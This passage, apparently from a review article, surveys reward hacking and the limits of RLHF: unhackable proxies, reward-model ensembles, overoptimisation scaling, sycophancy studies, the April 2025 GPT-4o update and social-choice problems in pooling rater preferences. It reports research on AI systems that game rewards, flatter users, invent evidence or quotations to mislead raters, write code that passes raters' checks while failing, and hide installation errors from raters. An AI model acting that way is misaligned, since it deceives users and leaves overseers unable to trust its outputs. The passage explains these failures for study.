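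The reason is easier to see on a map where each policy is a point and each reward function slopes evenly uphill in one direction. If two reward functions slope in even slightly different directions, some short step goes up on one and down on the other. An open set of policies always has room for that step. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because those policies also form an open set.

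A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so it may contain no two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Policies that never act at random form a finite set in these environments, which is why the robot with fixed habits was safe.

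The theorem is consistent with the existence proof in DeepMind's 2018 agenda. That proof required only that the best policy under some reward function behave well, while unhackability requires the proxy and the true reward to agree about every pair of policies, including bad ones that training may never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it treats a proxy as hackable even if the only disagreement concerns a policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, such as a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore never cause trouble, and they note that people had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". Preventing reward hacking then requires limiting the available policies or how hard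 training optimises, and they recommend checking a trained policy before deployment.

### Ensembles with shared mistakes

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should leave fewer mistakes to exploit. The 2017 system already averaged three. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this idea with a gold model and reported that ensembles reduced overoptimization.

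Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using comparisons made by people. The Google team pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models per task. At each size, the 25 reward models for a task typically had accuracies within a percentage point of each other on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about the outputs of optimised policies. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time.

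For summaries, the team sampled 64 candidates from the starting policy and kept the one with the highest reward. A larger reward model preferred this summary to an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3 percent when an ensemble of five with shared pretraining had, and 90 percent when the five had been pretrained separately. Separate pretraining is expensive, but it makes the members' errors less alike.

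Every reward model in an ensemble still shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because vague summaries have fewer details to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree usefully about close calls. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which makes their agreement misleading.

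A later experiment that used language models as judges had the same outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models evaluated a policy's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The ensemble's reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and the policy's accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

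### Fresh labels and their diminishing returns

Ibarz's results favour continued feedback, and the formula for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of how much it helps. Suppose that developers divide a training run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by

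$$b\,d \log k.$$

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. New labels also don't reduce the part of the loss that comes from noise.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulation with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the learned reward models came closer to the gold one, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. The most robust approach was to restart each round from the original policy, which avoided carrying over flaws learned in earlier rounds but left less flexibility for optimisation. The result suggests that developers who pay raters should fund a few well-separated rounds before paying for constant supervision, although the simulation used no human raters.

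Another proposal is to update the reward model using the policy's hidden states, which are its internal activations while processing text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy's hidden states differed clearly between eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones. The proposed reward model therefore adapts to these states as the policy changes, which makes a fixed pattern such as apologising harder to exploit. Hidden states can show that the policy has started to write differently, but only human judgements can establish whether people want the apologies.

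### Deciding when to stop

The remaining defences limit optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists several, including a fixed budget for KL divergence, lower rewards for responses unlike those in the data, bounds on the reward, and warning signs for when to stop training. It argues that none is enough alone, because less optimisation doesn't repair a bad reward, and a reshaped reward still fails with enough optimisation. The survey recommends combining limits on the policy's movement with changes to the reward.

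A budget needs a size, and the 2022 formulas don't say how it should depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

This is because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so they can't identify the best of a much larger number. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $N$ responses is only about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above average. The budget should therefore grow with $\log M$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation.

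They tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises it by only about 40 percent. Collecting more labels of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make heavy optimisation safe.

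Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model, without using human labels or training any policies. Their rule describes how the budget should grow but does not set its size for a particular reward model. In a simulation, researchers can find the right stopping point from the gold score. A laboratory has only the proxy score, which is still rising when the true score starts to fall, so it has to keep asking people to judge samples throughout training.

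## Systems that learn to please or mislead their raters

Human judgements of fresh samples can correct a reward model that no longer predicts its raters' choices, but the raters' own mistakes remain. If people often prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the wrong answer higher. Training will then make such answers more common.

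Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The true reward $R^*$ is what the developers want, for instance that an answer is correct. The human reward $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating that a person with limited time gives. The training reward $R^{\text{train}}$ is a cheaper stand-in for that rating, usually a reward model. The gap between the training reward and the true one is the sum of two errors:

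$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = (R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}) + (R^{\text{human}} - R^*).$$

A fitting error is a difference between the reward model and the raters, and a judgement error is a difference between the raters and the truth. More comparisons or a larger reward model reduce fitting error but do not affect judgement error. The 2022 overoptimisation experiments measured only fitting error. The gripper that only appeared to hold an object was rewarded because raters made a judgement error.

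Training can turn a modest majority among raters into near certainty in the policy. Suppose 60 percent of raters pick the confident wrong answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model with no fitting error will score that answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Suppose also that the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, and that training uses a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy then favours the wrong answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it writes that answer 98 percent of the time.

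Developers can also catch fitting errors more easily than judgement errors, since anyone who reads a summary ending in "pls halp" can see that something is wrong. An answer that exploits a judgement error looks right to the people checking it, who may include the developers.

### Flattery in five assistants

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is the best-studied result of judgement error. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, on four kinds of task. The assistants, all trained with human feedback, were Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2.

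The assistants commented on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They commented more positively on the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negatively when the user claimed to dislike it.

The models also answered factual questions, after which the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Giving way can be sensible, since users are sometimes right, but these users gave no reason for their doubt.

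Assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27 percent when users suggested a wrong answer, even though the users said they were really not sure. Llama 2 lost the most accuracy, and GPT-4 was the most robust. Finally, users asked for an analysis of a famous poem but credited it to the wrong poet. Assistants that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" often discussed it as Sylvia Plath's work if the user had credited it to her.

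### What the comparisons reward

Human feedback was one thing that these assistants had in common, so Sharma and colleagues examined the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The team then fitted

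$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight, inferred from the choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward model simple enough for a person to read. That model correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices it had not been fitted to, compared with about 72 percent for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

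Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature shifted that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but under the KL penalty in the earlier example, even a preference of 56 to 44 becomes odds of about 11 to 1 if nothing else distinguishes the responses.

Optimising against a learned reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to select the best of up to 32 responses. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy, agreeing with users' wrong answers and repeating their mistaken attributions. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repetition of mistaken attributions increased. When the team placed a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation, selection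 with the same reward model consistently produced less sycophantic responses. The reward model could evidently distinguish these responses from sycophantic ones, so its ordinary scores probably reflected raters' preferences more than an inability to detect sycophancy.

To measure how often a persuasive falsehood is preferred to the truth, the team collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level included the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the claim that all cells have a nucleus. They then had a model write a convincing defence of each misconception and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. They also had it write a refutation of each.

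Claude 2's reward model scored a defence of the user's misconception above a bare "I don't think that's right" 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred a full refutation to the defence, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the defence 45 percent of the time. Five crowd workers, who were told not to look anything up, also compared each pair. They tended to prefer the refutation too, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of these workers was the user who held the belief, so they made mistakes because they found some false arguments convincing, not because they were flattered.

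### Wrong answers that pass inspection

The false arguments in that experiment came from a model instructed to deceive. Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary training produces such arguments without that instruction. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each, small even in 2024, and chose tasks with known answers.

In one task, the models read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for their choice. Thirty-five people experienced in such reading had three minutes to judge each response. In the other task, the models wrote a Python program. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, people judged the responses that the models gave to 250 questions before and after reinforcement learning.

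For the reading task, the team trained separate policies against two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots, and the other on the verdicts of evaluators who judged similar answers and arguments without a time limit. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, and this reward matched a rater's verdicts almost as well as another rater's verdicts did.

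Real accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. The table shows what happened to the raters' judgements, in percent.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in responses approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong responses approved | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

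The raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so they had not become careless. The change was in the responses. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and it could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and contained plausible quotations and statistics. The trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which left the students to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test suite, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier version's program.

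When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong responses misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning. The experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from fitting error and how much from judgement error. But the people who approved the wrong answers had not helped train the reward models, so the policy had found weaknesses that human judges share.

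The team also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study.

### Hiding a failed installation

If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the share of answers that raters wrongly approve is the average amount by which they overestimate the system. Lang and colleagues analyse such overestimates when the rater can't see everything. Their formula for how good a system's behaviour looks to a rater covers the gripper case.

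An assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the attempt, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 because the user would rather know. The rater sees only a log, so if it shows the driver but not CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure.

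Suppose that the attempt succeeds half the time, and that a rater who sees such a log thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden failure. The log then looks worth

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 6) = -2.$$

An openly reported failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. The hidden failure is worth −5 but looks better to raters than the reported one. The table gives each policy's average value and how good it looks to raters who are more or less suspicious of a log that shows no errors.

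| Policy after installing the driver | True value | Looks, at 50% suspicion | Looks, at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

With the trusting rater, training selects the policy that hides errors. If $r$ is the extra cost of hiding a failure, this happens whenever the rater's suspicion is below

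$$\frac{5}{5 + r},$$

which is 83 percent here. A user who minds concealment more needs less suspicion to prevent it, and at $r = 5$ the threshold falls to 50 percent.

A rater's suspicion can also lead training to select the worse action. If CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing, the assistant should stop, because an open attempt averages −2.5. But stopping leaves a silent log, which a rater with 90 percent suspicion values at −4.4, so training selects the open attempt. The assistant then attempts an installation that will probably fail, in order to show that it isn't hiding anything.

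Lang and colleagues tested their repair, which models what raters can't see, in four toy settings. The standard method failed to find the best policy in any of them. The repaired method found it in three, one of them by luck according to the paper, but in the 50 percent case above it still chose a policy that hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the rater values suppressing them versus leaving them visible.

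### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

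The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Users who click these buttons are rating answers about their own ideas or plans, whereas contractors usually rate answers to someone else's question. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

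Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it could miss sycophancy in much the same way as the new reward signal. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the signal it trained on partly contradicted that objective.

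OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It said it would test for sycophancy before releases and block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to take testers' impressions more seriously, try some models with volunteers first, and give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback. Most of these measures have someone other than the satisfied user check the model.

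### Sycophancy in 2026

A year later, Anthropic published an estimate for its own assistant, quoted in Willison (2026). An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The figure was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. This evidence is useful because it comes from real use, but both the conversations and the classifier are Anthropic's.

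Comparisons between companies are harder to find. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy rates dated April 2026 for models from several laboratories. The rates range from 2 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 68 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 53 percent and its older GPT-4o at 34 percent. These figures are second-hand and deserve little weight until someone checks them against the original study. If they are roughly right, newer models are not reliably less sycophantic, and developers have much more control over sycophancy than they would if it came from a fixed flaw in human feedback.

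The most detailed measurements come from small open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. One of its tests came from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studies social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. The test includes posts from a forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The table shows the average score of the three models, and higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

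| Behaviour tested | After pretraining | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when challenged | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of demonstrations may matter more than raters' preferences. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning and suspected that it came from earlier stages of training.

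In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 checkpoints and found that pretrained models rarely drop a stated answer when the user objects, while every model with further training does. This conflicts with the high pretraining score in the table's first row, possibly because a model with no training in conversation is hard to test in one, and the two teams handled that differently. Both teams agree that the behaviour is present once a model has learned from demonstrations.

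These results weaken the claim that raters' preferences are the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out human feedback as a cause. The three open models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model that a policy could exploit during long training. Developers also often take demonstrations from existing models, and if those models were trained with human feedback, some of the sycophancy in the demonstrations may have come from raters. The GPT-4o update shows that changing the feedback can still make a finished product much worse within one release.

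### How much better judges help

A perfect judge would help a great deal, since many of these failures involved hurried people without expert knowledge. For each of the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the one the judge preferred. About 75 percent of the chosen responses were sycophantic when the judge was Claude 2's reward model, compared with about 25 percent when it was an ideal judge that always picks a truthful response if there is one. In that 25 percent of cases, none of the 4,096 responses refuted the misconception.

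Real improvements have achieved less. In the reading experiment, the evaluators whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had as much time as they wanted, yet approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with that model, compared with 23.5 with the one from Chatbot Arena. The reward model may not have captured the care the evaluators took. They had also judged only arguments written by people and GPT-4, never those written by the policy being trained.

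Wen and colleagues paid their raters $3 for a correct judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for an incorrect one, but the trained policy still misled them. The study did not compare pay rates or raters of different ability, so it can't show how much higher pay or more able raters would help.

Saunders and colleagues did at least measure the effect of assisting raters. Model-written critiques raised the share of hidden flaws that raters found from about a quarter to just under half. However, people had written those flaws, and no policy had been trained against the assisted raters. Such training would reward a policy for the kinds of error that both the raters and their assistant miss, so the share they catch could fall.

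## What comparisons cannot convey: error, disagreement and strength of preference

A comparison records which of two answers a rater picked, but not why they picked it or how strongly they preferred it. More careful raters would make fewer mistakes, but their comparisons would still lack this information. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists these gaps among 23 problems with RLHF. It groups the problems by whether they arise in collecting feedback, fitting the reward model or training the policy. It also separates tractable problems, which better practice could address within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which developers could overcome only by using a method other than RLHF.

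| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

Casper and colleagues call rater error a tractable problem when raters can't see everything, as when they approved the fake grasp. Developers can show raters whatever the policy observes, though it may be hard to present comprehensibly. Error is a fundamental problem when raters see everything but can't judge a difficult task, because human ability has limits. Casper and colleagues also call it fundamental that people can be misled, because human fallibility can't be fully overcome and training pushes the policy to exploit it.

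The label "fundamental" fits less well for another problem the review puts in that category, that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. The review's appendix describes this as a broader limitation of AI alignment, and a developer who trained a separate reward model for each group would still be using RLHF. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is soft and that some classifications are borderline.

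### Separating wants from mistakes

Suppose a rater chooses a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. She may want accuracy and have been fooled by the tone, or she may like confident answers. Training should correct for her choice in the first case and follow it in the second, but the recorded choice is the same in both.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone can't settle such questions. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observed behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward.

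Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Some of the simplest are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst action.

All of these explanations fit everything the person will ever do. A realistic explanation has to include the details of human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every realistic explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the reverse and systematically fails to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program, so these results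 depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones.

Their theorem concerns behaviour in general, but comparisons have the same problem. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the better option the likelier choice. Suppose that raters instead tended to choose the worse one:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_1 - r_2}}.$$

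If a formula assumed that people tend to choose the option they value less, a reward model with the sign of every score reversed would fit the same choices equally well. Developers reject this formula because it is absurd as an account of people, a judgment they did not learn from the comparisons.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements "normative assumptions". They think people share many of them, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. The designer of a reward model still writes this part of the specification by hand. The 2017 system assumed that raters err more often when two clips are close in value, and that they answer at random 10 percent of the time. Neither assumption allows for a steady bias towards confident answers. The handwritten part is far shorter than a list of everything a robot shouldn't break, but an error in it can affect every score.

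### Sixty against forty

Disagreement causes trouble even when nobody makes a mistake. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63 and 77 percent, a range that includes InstructGPT's raters, and point out that current methods treat the remaining differences as noise. Suppose that raters value two answers as follows:

| | Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 1 | 0 |
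| Minority | 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 2.0 |

B is worth more than three times as much as A on average. But if all raters pick the answer they value more, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks it above B. Even with a KL penalty, the trained policy may then answer A almost every time, just as it may give the confident wrong answer that 60 percent of raters picked.

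Casper and colleagues give a similar example in which a single evaluator always values A at 1. The evaluator recognises that B is worth 10 on 40 percent of occasions and overlooks its value on the rest. The comparisons again favour A, so the data can be the same whether a minority strongly prefers B or raters often miss its merit.

The result changes if raters choose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry formula describes. The majority cares little and will often pick B, so A wins only

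$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.007 \approx 0.44$$

of the comparisons, and B ranks higher. Random errors therefore carry some information about strength of preference, but only while values are close together. If every value in the table were five times larger, both groups would almost always pick their favourite, and A would again win about 60 percent of the time.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much value such pooling can lose. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. Values run from 0 to 1, and a number $s$ sets how sharply users' choices follow them. When $s$ is large and each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $s/2$. RLHF's distortion is at least about $s$, and it can grow exponentially with $s$ when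 training has to keep the policy near its starting model. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers no rival policy can beat more than half the time, rather than fitting a single score. Its distortion is about $s/2$ with or without that constraint. These are theoretical worst cases, so they don't show how much value any actual chatbot loses.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

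*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns from raters who disagree. The paper uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. In its example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave out the grants, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the students who need the money.

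With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any option any score, a Bradley-Terry reward provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. With two options this is a majority vote, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank X first, Y second and Z last, while 40 percent rank Y first, Z second and X last. Y wins an average of 70 percent of its comparisons and X wins 60 percent, so Y gets the higher reward even though most raters prefer X.

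| | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Y comes first although most raters prefer X. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, which may be a reasonable compromise here. But X would have won if the raters had not seen Z, so the order of two answers can depend on a third that nobody ranks first.

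The majority could also make X win by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would reduce Y's count to 40 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive to misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive. Its main example is following one randomly chosen person's preferences, which allows no compromise.

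Reward models used in practice can't assign arbitrary scores to options, and this can make the ranking worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a proof by Ge and others that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons can rank an option below one that every rater likes less. Majorities can also prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which no single set of scores can represent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. However, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites work in which RLHF does respect majority preferences under a practical assumption about how people label the data.

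### Scores with a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models, which give each response a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that a hidden factor is affecting raters' choices. They tested the idea on Anthropic data in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels to distinguish the two. The table shows how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's restrictions), and how often its scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness.

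| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score comes from near the bottom of each response's range, so a helpful but harmful response scores low. It roughly halved the ordinary model's failures but lowered agreement about helpfulness by two points. These figures describe how reward models rank prepared responses, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave. The same caution would be wrong for the Pell Grant information, which most students slightly dislike and a few badly need. That split makes its range wide too, so a score from the bottom of the range would help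 to exclude it.

### Asking people how much they care

Comparisons leave out strength of preference even when there is only one person to satisfy. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style on two prompts. The second model wins two comparisons to one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no method based only on such comparisons can always find the model its developer would prefer. Two developers can make identical comparisons but want different models, because they agree about the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more.

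Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Raters said this took about 6 to 10 percent longer than plain comparisons. In a simplified test, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the payment amounts selected the preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for training on choices alone.

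The gain was smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot in the usual way. Training with amounts led the chatbot to favour the raters' choice in 51.6 percent of new pairs, compared with 51.1 percent without amounts. When they gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. Training with amounts did worse where the responses differed only in style, which fits the aim of focusing on more important differences.

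The payments were hypothetical, and money is hard to compare between people because a rich rater may offer more for a trivial improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's usual spread. This adjusts for wealth, but it also hides the difference between a rater who cares a great deal about most answers and one who hardly cares. That difference could decide a sixty-forty split. In their theory, they avoid the problem by counting only the developer's preferences.

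### Separate models and wider samples

If groups want different things, developers can train more than one reward model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a version in which a shared network learns a few basic reward functions and each person has a set of weights for combining them. The developer then needs only a few numbers per person, but has to record who made each comparison. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that anonymous choices between two options aren't enough to recover a mixture of reward functions.

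A developer who wants one policy for everybody still has to combine the groups' preferences. MaxMin-RLHF favours the group that is worst off, while *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes representing groups in proportion to their size. The next table applies these ideas to the sixty-forty example.

| Policy | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
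| Always B | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| A 60% of the time, in proportion to group size | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.16 |
| A 83% of the time, best for the worst-off group | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Each person's favourite | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |

Giving each person their own answer works best, provided that one person's answer doesn't affect anybody else. The proportional policy requires only the 60/40 split, which comparisons supply. Choosing B for its higher average, or balancing the groups' values, requires knowing that the minority cares five times as much. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), pluralistic methods change the electorate but don't by themselves solve the problems of aggregation.

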